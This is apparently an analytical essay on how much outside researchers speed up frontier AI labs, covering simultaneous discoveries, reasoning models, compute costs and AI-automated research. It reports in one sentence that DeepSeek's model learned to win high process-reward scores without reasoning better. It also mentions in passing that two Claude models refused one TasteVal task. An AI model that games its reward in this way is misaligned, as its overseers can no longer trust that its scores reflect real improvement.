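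According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton argued that when a discovery has only one discoverer, others would have made it too if that person hadn't made it first. He also argued that scientists' anxiety about being first shows how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein's survey weakens this second argument, because scientists were far more anxious than the risk of being beaten justified. The first argument is almost impossible to test for any discovery that people noticed at once.

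How long others take to find the same idea can be measured when people ignored the first discoverer. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists arrived at them separately in 1900, so his lead was 34 years. But because hardly anyone had used his paper in the meantime, it sped up genetics very little, and the field began at about the time it would have begun without him.

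A near tie can also mislead, because it shows how replaceable a researcher was for the last step of a discovery but is little evidence about the first step. Albert Einstein and the mathematician David Hilbert reached the final equations of general relativity within days of each other in November 1915, and people sometimes cite this as proof that Einstein was replaceable. But Einstein had published the starting idea in 1907, and in 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann had proposed describing gravity as curved spacetime, so Hilbert joined a project whose direction was already public.

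Groups that can't read each other's work give a better test. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed public-key encryption in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. American academics published essentially the same method, now called RSA, in 1977. The British government kept its version secret until 1997, so for twenty years outsiders could not tell from the public record that GCHQ had been about four years ahead. A frontier lab could have a similar undisclosed lead in planning today.

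When whole research communities are cut off from each other, they often seem to move toward different topics instead of finding the same things. Clancy describes how the First World War delayed enemy journals by more than a year. The share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85% from its pre-war level, and the two sides' paper titles grew steadily less alike. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed entire subjects that few Americans studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years before he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems.

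Labs and universities are only partly isolated from each other, because they use many of the same models and people move between them. But if labs publish less and outside groups can't see what they are doing, the two may increasingly work on different things. Labs would then take longer to find an unusual idea that an outside group already had.

### Chain of thought and tree search

OpenAI began giving selected users access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Christiano, who worked there at the time, later wrote that several people independently got it to reason in writing within two months, and that OpenAI staff had discussed the idea before training the model. In February 2021 two independent researchers, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, described prompts that told GPT-3 to split a problem into steps. In November 2021 a team mostly at Google reported training models to write out intermediate work.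 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google coined the term "chain-of-thought prompting" in a paper published on 28 January 2022.

About a year and a half therefore passed between the first users' discovery and Wei's paper, somewhat less than the "few years" that Conjecture's staff described. If Christiano remembers correctly, the users had no lead over OpenAI, though they may have had one of up to eighteen months over Google. Christiano blamed the slow spread on limited access to GPT-3 and on the trick not yet working very well. Inventing the trick took only weeks, so most of the delay came afterwards. An outsider who had carefully measured its benefit in late 2020 might have saved labs more time than the people who first thought of it.

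Tree search over a language model's reasoning produced a much tighter cluster:

| Date in May 2023 | First author and affiliations | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Jieyi Long, Theta Labs | Solved Sudoku puzzles, with a separate checker that sent the model back from dead ends |
| 17 | Shunyu Yao, Princeton, with Google DeepMind | Had the model propose several next thoughts and judge which were promising |
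| 24 | Shibo Hao, University of California San Diego, with the University of Florida | Had the model predict the state that each step would lead to, and searched over the predictions |

Three teams finished their papers within nine days of each other, no more than ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A better model had probably made the idea worth trying for everyone at once. If any one of the three teams had not published, the general idea would have reached the labs at most a few days later. DeepMind didn't have to wait even that long, because its own researchers co-wrote the second paper.

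A fourth team may also have abandoned its project after reading these papers. Hill and Stein list this as one of the main obstacles to studying races in most fields, since scooped projects often don't appear in publication records. Missing these projects makes outside ideas look less replaceable than they are.

The three systems differed, however. Only the San Diego team used the language model as a world model, which is the part that the click-predicting agent needs. The gap is a matter of days if all three count as one discovery, but longer if it is measured to when a second group would have planned with predicted states. The estimated lead time can therefore change a lot depending on how broadly a researcher describes the idea, which is the old complaint against Ogburn and Thomas.

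Two teams published real versions of the click-predicting agent 24 days apart. On 17 October 2024, a team led from Yonsei University in Seoul published a web agent that predicts how a page will change before it acts, partly to prevent errors such as repeatedly buying a non-refundable flight ticket. On 10 November, a team from Ohio State University and the start-up Orby AI published an agent that asks a language model to imagine the result of each candidate click and picks the best. Neither team had a frontier lab's resources, and no lab published when it had the idea, so a lab could have been a year ahead of both teams or a year behind. But unless the first paper prompted the second, it can't have made the idea for this kind of scaffold public much more than a month sooner.

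### EfficientZero and the idea DeepMind left alone

A lab can leave an idea unused for years even when it seems obvious. In November 2019 DeepMind published MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans by searching through it. In July 2020 a small academic group published SPR, which did no search but learned more from each frame by predicting its own compressed description of future frames. In October 2021 a team led from Tsinghua University, with a member from Berkeley, published EfficientZero, which combined the two approaches. It learned Atari games from about two hours of play and scored nearly three times as high as the previous best method.

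Four days later, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the result in a conversation on how suddenly AI progresses. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects sudden jumps, thought it contradicted Christiano's view that progress is steady in areas where many people are trying. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, said the central addition seemed "super obvious" and that people had been talking about it in about 2018. She was confused that DeepMind hadn't already tried it.

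Christiano doubted that DeepMind had tried to win on this test. MuZero didn't hold the record on the test when it came out. He said that if DeepMind had put in as much effort as the Tsinghua team and failed, he would have given a later team of similar size only a 10–20% chance of a big advance. He also thought that academics could have predicted the benefit of combining SPR with search but found MuZero hard to reproduce. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, speculated that the change might have hurt performance at board games when the company wanted one algorithm for everything.

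The combination was available for fifteen months after SPR, and the basic idea for about three years, before anyone published it. This delay is good evidence that a capable lab can overlook something useful, or at least leave it for others, when it has no strong reason to look for it. It is weaker evidence that the Tsinghua team was irreplaceable, because the main obstacle seems to have been engineering work that another group could have done.

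Yudkowsky replied that the line of research that leads to powerful AI might be neglected in the same way until shortly before it matters. Christiano expected money to prevent this. He thought anything close to transforming the world would have more people working on it than language models had in 2021. He said he would be very surprised if the Atari paper became a crucial ingredient in making robots work, but he accepted that ten competent people might beat Google Translate.

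Christiano's condition now holds for agents that use web browsers. Labs have customers who would pay for a better agent, and fifteen months would be a long time for an obvious improvement to go untried. Robot planners that learn from video are closer to the Atari case, because fewer groups work on them and they need a lot of engineering before the benefit shows.

### Human feedback

Christiano first wrote about the approach behind RLHF in 2015. He says most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. In June 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a system that learned games and simulated movements from people's comparisons of short clips. OpenAI published its first results from using the method on language models in September 2019, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

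Habryka doubted that RLHF was inevitable, since he knew of no unconnected lab that had built it. No such lab seems to have built a comparable system before ChatGPT. Habryka overlooked Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback that DeepMind described in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. But DeepMind was connected to the earlier work, since it had co-written the 2017 paper, and Irving, by then at DeepMind, was one of Sparrow's authors.

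Every lab could read OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 paper on training agents from preferences, so none could invent the method independently after that. The lack of an independent discovery therefore doesn't prove a long lead. The years before 2017 are more informative. French researchers had trained simple agents from an expert's preferences by 2011, so the core idea was public for six years before OpenAI and DeepMind made it work with modern neural networks. This suggests that someone who takes an unfashionable idea seriously can be years ahead of others.

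Even a lead of several years on human feedback would have brought ChatGPT forward by less than that, because the method needed better language models. In mid-2017 Christiano and a colleague tried it on an older kind of model, and the results didn't look good enough to continue. A lab that started on the method in 2020 could have spent the years in between on something else and still had time to catch up.

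### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. It kept the details secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1, DeepSeek published R1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published Kimi k1.5. Both companies gave detailed accounts of how they had rewarded their models for reaching correct answers.

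Either of the companies behind the two January papers would probably have reached the result without the other, but their work was not fully independent, because both had seen o1. They knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked and was worth a large amount of compute, much as Hilbert knew from Einstein's earlier papers where to look. The 130 days between the announcement and the papers measure how quickly a well-equipped company can follow a public demonstration. Without one, it would probably have taken longer.

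Others may not need much longer to find the same idea on their own. DeepSeek published a reinforcement-learning method for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, and used the same method to train R1. Outside researchers had been close to the idea even earlier. In March 2022, thirty months before o1, a team led from Stanford published STaR, which trained a language model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. However, STaR used a far weaker model and didn't produce the long, self-correcting reasoning that made o1 impressive.

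Public release dates also understate how far ahead OpenAI was. News of its secret reasoning project, then called Q*, leaked in November 2023. OpenAI's lead over R1 was at least fourteen months when counted from the leak, rather than four when counted from o1's public release. An outsider who published the o1 recipe in early 2024 would have seemed to beat OpenAI by more than half a year but would have taught it little. The researcher therefore needs to estimate a separate lead time for each company that might use her method.

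### World models for robots

For a more recent case, involving planning with world models, publication dates are available for both the university's work and the company's. In November 2024 a team at New York University published DINO-WM, which plans with compressed images, as JEPA systems do. Seven months later, in June 2025, Meta published V-JEPA 2, whose robot version works in a similar way. But LeCun was an author of both papers, as a professor at the university and as Meta's chief AI scientist. The gap therefore gives some indication of how long the work took at Meta's scale, but not of when Meta would have thought of it without him.

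The stack of world models that AMI and its partners published in October 2026 is too new for a comparison. LeCun's former colleagues at Meta know his plans well, so a stacked planner from them would be weak evidence of how long a lab needs to find the idea unaided. One from a lab with no such connection would be stronger evidence, if the lab had started work on it before October.

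## What the labs' compute and automated research add

When teams in Seoul and Ohio published their web agents 24 days apart in late 2024, people still did nearly all AI research. Since then the labs have bought far more computing power, and AI systems have taken over part of their research. Both changes could help a lab reach an idea before an outside group does, so the gaps between past discoveries may overstate how long a lab would take today.

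### What eight GPUs can still do

Outside groups may be unable to afford the experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power researchers used to develop 36 pre-training methods. All 36 were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, leading open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, or in the earlier models they were based on. For each method, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and noted the combined speed of the hardware.

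Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the methods. The transformer paper, one of Sutskever's examples of a breakthrough that needed little compute, used eight GPUs whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Barnett's table has no hardware figure for 13 of the methods, but estimating from their operation counts barely changes the result. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would have needed about eight months or longer for nine of the 13, and less than six weeks for the other four.

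The experiments are getting bigger, though. Excluding methods that needed almost no computing, the number of operations per paper grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year, but hardware speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. A group with a fixed budget therefore fell behind by a factor of about 1.65 a year, or 12 over five years. If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will use about a thousand H100s. But these figures measure what researchers used, which may be much more than they needed, since a team with a thousand GPUs has little reason to test whether fifty would be enough.

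Barnett's appendix labels seven of the 36 methods as academic:

| Method | Year | What it does | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | Gives different parts of a GPU program different jobs | 0.005 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into the pieces a model reads | 0.02 |
| AdamW | 2017 | Adjusts a network's parameters during training | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 0.15 |
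| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up the transformer's central calculation | 2.5 |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | Splits a long text across many chips | 400 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Ends training on better text | Not given |

Universities supplied four of the ten methods from before 2020, but only three of the 26 later ones. The two most recent also took a lot of compute. Context parallelism used hardware equivalent to 400 H100s, and the 2024 data experiments would have taken eight H100s about 15 months.

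Seven is too low a count of outside groups, because Barnett's "industry" label covers any company. Rotary position embedding, which both models use to track word order, came from Zhuiyi Technology, a little-known Chinese company, and one of the low-precision methods came from the British chip designer Graphcore. Developers also tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 methods Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

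Barnett could count only the experiments that researchers reported. If they ran nine failed experiments for each one in a paper, they used ten times as much compute as he counted. He also had to leave out closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which may rely on unpublished methods. He looked only at pre-training, so the list contains no scaffolds or planning methods. These usually take much less compute to develop, so half is probably too low a share for agents that predict clicks.

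### Methods that pay off only at scale

Barnett's list gives a minor change the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to measure how much each change had contributed. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models of up to 29 million parameters and removed one improvement at a time to see how much compute it had saved.

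Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains had predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so their effects partly overlapped. On a logarithmic scale, which is used to convert gains into months, the combined gain was about two-thirds of the predicted one. If the gains from scaffolds overlap as much, a fivefold gain that is worth 4.9 months by itself would be worth about 3.3 months to a lab that already uses several other methods.

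The team began to find the rest of the 22,000 when it compared models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments, and to 352-fold when the team extrapolated to the compute of 2023. Another 3.7-fold came from a correction DeepMind published in 2022, which showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer and this correction together account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long and depends heavily on how fast the LSTM falls behind, but the two changes still explained most of the gain when the team varied that rate by 25% in either direction.

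A small group can invent a method like this without being able to see its value. Suppose a method's gain doubles whenever training compute grows 100-fold, and a university team measures a 1.05-fold gain on its own small models. At a million times the compute, the gain would be 8.4-fold. But if the team's results vary by 10% from one training run to the next, it can't easily tell a 5% improvement from chance. The team may drop the method, or publish it as a minor trick that no lab tries. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even make small models worse and large ones better, in which case the team's experiments would give it good reason to reject a method that works at scale.

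Labs can make the same mistake. OpenAI researchers gave the advice in 2020 that DeepMind later corrected, and subsequent work traced their error partly to experiments on models that were too small. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments in DeepMind's paper used about 2,600 times as many operations as those in the transformer paper. DeepMind's experiments would have taken more than a year on eight H100s. So of the two changes that mattered most, an outside group would have had enough compute to invent only the transformer, and would have needed a larger computer to learn how good it was.

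This also weakens the argument that finding a decisive idea years early must bring capable AI years closer. If the transformer had been invented in 2012, it would have given only a modest improvement when run on that year's computers. Most of the benefit would have come only after labs bought more chips.

The study doesn't cover agent scaffolds, but Gundlach and colleagues say that the benefits of scaffolds may also depend on scale. The researcher with the click-predicting agent can check this by renting a large model for an afternoon. Someone who trains world models for robots would have a harder time checking. In Meta's RoboJEPA experiments, only models trained with more than 10²² calculations succeeded at the hardest simulated tasks. One such run would occupy four H100s for about ten weeks. A university team would probably have started with smaller models, seen them all fail and concluded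 that the approach didn't work.

### Novel papers and successful models

Outside groups might still think of things the labs don't, even if they can't outspend them. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), Liang, Zhuang and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of conference papers from 1995 to 2020. They measured novelty by whether a paper cited work that other papers rarely cite together. In 2020, the median novelty score for purely academic teams was 2.8 times that for purely industrial ones.

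Companies did better on influence. Their papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than academic ones to be in the most-cited tenth, and in 2022 they produced 25 leading models while universities produced two. Teams of company and academic researchers wrote the most-cited papers, but that advantage disappeared once Liang and colleagues controlled for team size and field. Working with academics didn't make the companies' papers more novel.

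This fits the view that outside groups search where labs don't, but the evidence is rather indirect, because an odd list of references doesn't make an idea useful. For example, a paper that used a neural network to date medieval seals would score very well. The paper data also end two years before ChatGPT, and the two sides seem to have been moving closer together. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) found that academic and industrial language-processing papers grew more alike between 2000 and 2022, particularly after technological shifts. The more the two sides' topics overlap, the easier it is for a lab to reach an outside idea by itself. Both studies used only published papers, so neither can show what labs were working on in private.

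### AI systems that do research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August, coding agents in the company's own research were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's compute had also grown a lot over that period. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. People chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

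OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

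METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They compared how fast the company's scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the ratio as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If that is right, Anthropic's pace without that help would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes the company about 1.6 times as fast.

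OpenAI sees evidence that writing code and running experiments have sped up, but this doesn't show whether its staff also think of new methods sooner. It is harder to tell at Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The distinction matters because help with fixing code and help with thinking of new methods have very different effects on how replaceable an outside researcher is.

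*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two. In each of its eight tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, the AI system being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A fixed coding agent did the programming and ran everything on a single H100, with a limit of 40 GPU-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same job with the same coding agent. They compared each AI system with the best expert attempt on each task.

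The best expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025; before that, it doubled every 14 months. The quality of their final results has risen more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

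The AI agents have not produced new kinds of method. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the agents' submissions into four classes: tuned versions of a standard recipe, combinations of published parts, modifications of a published part, and inventions. None was an invention, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. This doesn't show that people are better at inventing, because the human experts' submissions were 20% tuned recipes, 72% combinations and 8% modifications, with no inventions either. The task had a clear score and allowed 40 hours on one GPU, which gave neither group much reason to invent.

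Real research rarely comes with such a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a similar gap between tests and daily work. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents complete internally with 80% success.

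TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which is where an outside researcher might differ most from a lab. The nearest evidence is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which compared models' and experienced researchers' judgments of which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The test has only 92 pairs, none of them about building better planners, but it suggests that in August models were still weak at judging what is worth trying.

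### What automation does to a head start

In the simple model of a speedup, the researcher's paper gave a lab a four-month head start, because the lab needed two months to adopt her method and would have needed six to get its own version into use. Suppose it would have taken four of those six months for someone at the lab to have the idea, and the other two to build and test it. The table shows what happens if AI makes parts of this process 1.6 times as fast.

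| What AI speeds up | Until the lab has the idea | Building and testing | Head start from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Building and testing | 4 months | 1.25 months | 4 months |
| Everything | 2.5 months | 1.25 months | 2.5 months |

Faster building and testing doesn't change the head start a paper gives a lab. The lab has to build the method whether the idea comes from the paper or from its own staff, so it saves the same time either way. The head start shrinks only if AI helps the lab come up with the idea, and this is the part of research where there is the least evidence that AI helps.

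Some ideas need little inspiration, however. A lab that tries thousands of combinations of known parts will find many useful ones, and the better models in TasteVal mostly produced combinations. The click-predicting agent is also a combination: a language model that predicts pages, a search over candidate clicks and a web browser. For a method like hers, the evidence favours a shorter head start than past discoveries suggest. A stack of world models that each learn their own description of a scene is further from anything AI models have been seen to propose, and the evidence doesn't show that automation has made such an idea any quicker to find.

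Automation could also increase the influence of outside work by testing papers that labs now overlook. Testing all of the roughly 6,500 papers in Hao and colleagues' collection at $282 each, the cost of a TasteVal run, would take less than $2 million, or about 0.02% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. A lab might then find a useful method within weeks that it would once have overlooked for years. Cheap tests would still miss methods that help only at scale, and many papers would need far more than one GPU to test. No lab has said how many outside methods its agents test, or how many of those it then uses.

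Adopting an idea also takes more work after a successful test. According to OpenAI, getting a new improvement into a core training run requires researchers to write evaluations, build infrastructure to test the idea at scale, and catch bugs or unsafe behaviour during training. A failure at any step can delay the rest. Agents that are good at watching training runs but bad at inference code will speed up some steps more than others, so adoption may get faster by much less than 1.6-fold. Reallocating compute, at least, is quick. When OpenAI restricted work on one of its models in August, about 85% of the freed compute went to other models within a week.

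### Planning methods for AI researchers

Planning research has an extra effect once agents do research, because a better planner may also be a better researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a scaffold that made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, until it had written a set amount or the current experiment had finished. The model began to write down numerical predictions of its results and conditions for abandoning an experiment, much like looking ahead before a click. It used its compute 1.38 times as efficiently, which equals about 1.4 months of progress, but cost 53% more to run. The 95% interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

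If the effect is real, it gives a rough estimate of how much a planning method speeds up the lab that uses it. AI-led research took about 12% of Anthropic's AI research compute in one week of July. Making that share 1.38 times as productive would be equivalent to adding 4.6% more research compute. If labour and compute matter equally, and software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress would be about 1.1% faster. Over a four-month head start, the lab would gain a little more than a day. If AI systems led all of the research, the lab would gain about eleven days from the same method.

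Automation may shorten the head start while making each month of it more valuable. Halving the head start to two months would cut the gain from eleven days to between five and six, which is still several times the gain at July's level of automation. This applies only to planning methods that work for research; a method that helps an agent use an airline's refund page would add very little.

### The same models for rent

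Outside groups can hire these AI researchers too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November on models that anyone can use, and OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. TasteVal used one H100, which many university groups can afford. At $282 a run, the $10,000 that might pay for a month of a researcher's labour would buy about 35 runs. (The best models won't help with everything. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks.)

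This makes outside groups more productive, but it probably doesn't help them catch up. A model that gets 2.3 times as much out of the university's four GPUs does the same for a lab's GPUs. Labs also have newer models than the ones they sell. On TasteVal's recent trend, a lab whose internal model is three months ahead of the public one gets about twice as much out of each experiment. Outside groups also lack compute more than labour, and OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks diminish.

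Renting the same models may also make outside groups easier to replace. If fifty teams ask one model what to try next, many will try the same thing, and so will the lab that built the model. A group keeps more of its advantage if it chooses an unfashionable problem itself, even if it lets the model design the experiments. TASTE suggests that people are still better than models at choosing problems.

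## Whether outside planning methods last once models improve

Even if a group chooses its own problem, solves it first and publishes the solution, it may not bring capable agents any closer, because the next model may not need the method. In the simple model of a speedup, the researcher's paper gave a lab a four-month head start, from month two to month six. If the lab finishes a new AI model in month four that plans just as well without the method, the head start lasts only two months, and the long-run gain falls from about six days to three. If the new model arrives within the first two months, the lab has no reason to adopt the method.

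### How training replaces a scaffold

A planning scaffold makes up for something the model doesn't do by itself. The click-predicting agent compares several clicks because the model alone tends to take the first one that looks good. Reinforcement learning can train the model to make such comparisons without being prompted to.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek did this for mathematics and programming. The company had its model write 16 answers to each question and rewarded an answer mainly for reaching the right result, whatever the reasoning. It then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

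advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek gave its model no worked examples at this stage, but the model began to check its work, back up and try other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

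A lab can train an agent to book trips in much the same way. It builds copies of some travel websites, has the model attempt thousands of bookings, and rewards those that would get the traveller to Lisbon on time and within budget. Attempts in which the model checks the last train succeed more often, so it learns to do this without a scaffold.

The scaffolds around leading coding agents are now fairly simple. METR (2026) describes OpenAI's Codex as a loop that takes one action after another. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start extra agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both come with long prompts that tell the model to keep to-do lists. The model has to do most of the planning itself, in its written reasoning.

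*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the clearest published case of a new model overtaking a scaffold. In 2024, OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The model was a version of o1 with extra training on programming. Its scaffold generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs the model had written, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The system scored 213 points out of 600. Picking 50 programs at random would have averaged 156, so the selection method added 57 points.

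OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which had been trained with more reinforcement learning. It used a much simpler rule to select 50 of o3's 1,024 attempts at each problem, and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but reliable program and compare its output with that of a faster one, which is part of what the scaffold had done for o1-ioi. The comparison doesn't show how much the old selection method would have added to o3's score.

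Groups without a model like o3 kept using similar methods. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups, much as OpenAI had. They reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) still combined reinforcement learning with repeated refinement of each answer. A scaffold that the leading lab doesn't need may still help other groups catch up, but that doesn't advance the frontier.

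### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

Before settling on rewarding final answers, DeepSeek tried two methods that outside researchers had studied heavily. One was tree search, which breaks an answer into parts and explores several ways to continue from each part. In this method, a separate network called the value model estimates how promising each unfinished answer is. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had also combined tree search with a value model.

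DeepSeek had trouble with tree search when it scaled up training. A language model can continue a text in far more ways than a chess player can move. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand at each point, but the model could then get stuck on an answer that was better than the nearby alternatives and still wrong. The value model was also hard to train because it had to judge half-finished reasoning. AlphaGo had improved by repeatedly training its value model and searching with the better version, but DeepSeek couldn't get this cycle to work for text.

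The other method was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the result. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether a step was right. Automatic labels could be unreliable, and people couldn't label enough steps by hand. The model being trained also learned to get high scores without reasoning better, and retraining the reward model to prevent this took more compute.

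DeepSeek said these failures didn't show that the methods were incapable of producing good reasoning models. Its objections were mainly about training. Once a model is trained, step scores can help rank its answers, and tree search can improve results if a good value model already exists. Simple voting also helped. When R1 answered each AIME question many times and submitted its most common answer, its accuracy rose from 79.8% to 86.7%, which removed about a third of its errors. Voting raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model without this training, from 9.3% to 13.4%, which removed less than a twentieth of its errors. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, so in this case it was more useful with the stronger model.

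Other researchers soon returned to search. *DeepSearch* (2025), published eight months after R1, put tree search inside reinforcement learning. It compared all the nodes on the edge of the tree to choose which to expand next, instead of working down from the top each time. One company's failure with one version of tree search is weak evidence against the whole approach.

Small models can hide the value of reinforcement learning too, as they did with Meta's robot world models. DeepSeek's first attempts used models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and they brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. (Another 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, did reach 22.3% with this training, compared with 7.9% for a version tuned to follow instructions.)

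### Yao's 5% and METR's measurements

Shunyu Yao helped invent Tree of Thoughts and ReAct, two of the best-known planning methods. In ReAct, a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. By April 2025 Yao had joined OpenAI, and in *The Second Half* he argued that a general recipe now beats most specialized methods. The recipe is to train a model on a huge amount of text, give it room to reason before it acts, and apply reinforcement learning. He wrote that "your novel method for a particular task might improve it by 5%", while OpenAI's next reasoning model might improve it by 30% without being aimed at that task.

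Both numbers are illustrations, and Yao gave no data for them. He was also writing about methods for a particular task, and he made an exception for researchers who "create new assumptions that break the recipe". In most tests, for example, an agent works without human input until it finishes, but a real customer answers questions and changes the request along the way. Most tests also treat each task separately, whereas an engineer gets faster as they get to know a company's code. Yao thought that new tests without these assumptions would force researchers to invent new methods, such as long-term memory. An outside group can build such a test without much compute.

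METR had measured something close to Yao's comparison in March 2024, on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. GPT-4 succeeded at about 5% of them with a simple scaffold and only its first stage of training. OpenAI's further training added 26 percentage points. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a scaffold that generated eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best action. Together, these changes added another 8 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

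OpenAI's training therefore added about three times as much as METR's scaffold work. The ratio was similar at the IOI, where o3 scored 183 points more than o1-ioi and the selection method had added 57. Both results support Yao's argument, though the ratio in his illustration was twice as large. METR's ratio could easily be wrong, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained GPT-4, which exaggerates the effect of training. METR also left obvious scaffold techniques untried.

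METR had trouble finding good outside agents to compare with its own. AutoGPT and a popular version of ReAct both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. LATS, the search agent that let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at programming problems, didn't fit the tasks, because it assumes that an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each. That assumption also fails for actions that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

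In February 2026, METR tested whether the labs' own scaffolds let newer models complete longer tasks. It compared Claude Code with a simple ReAct loop on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with METR's Triframe on GPT-5. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate those actions. When METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

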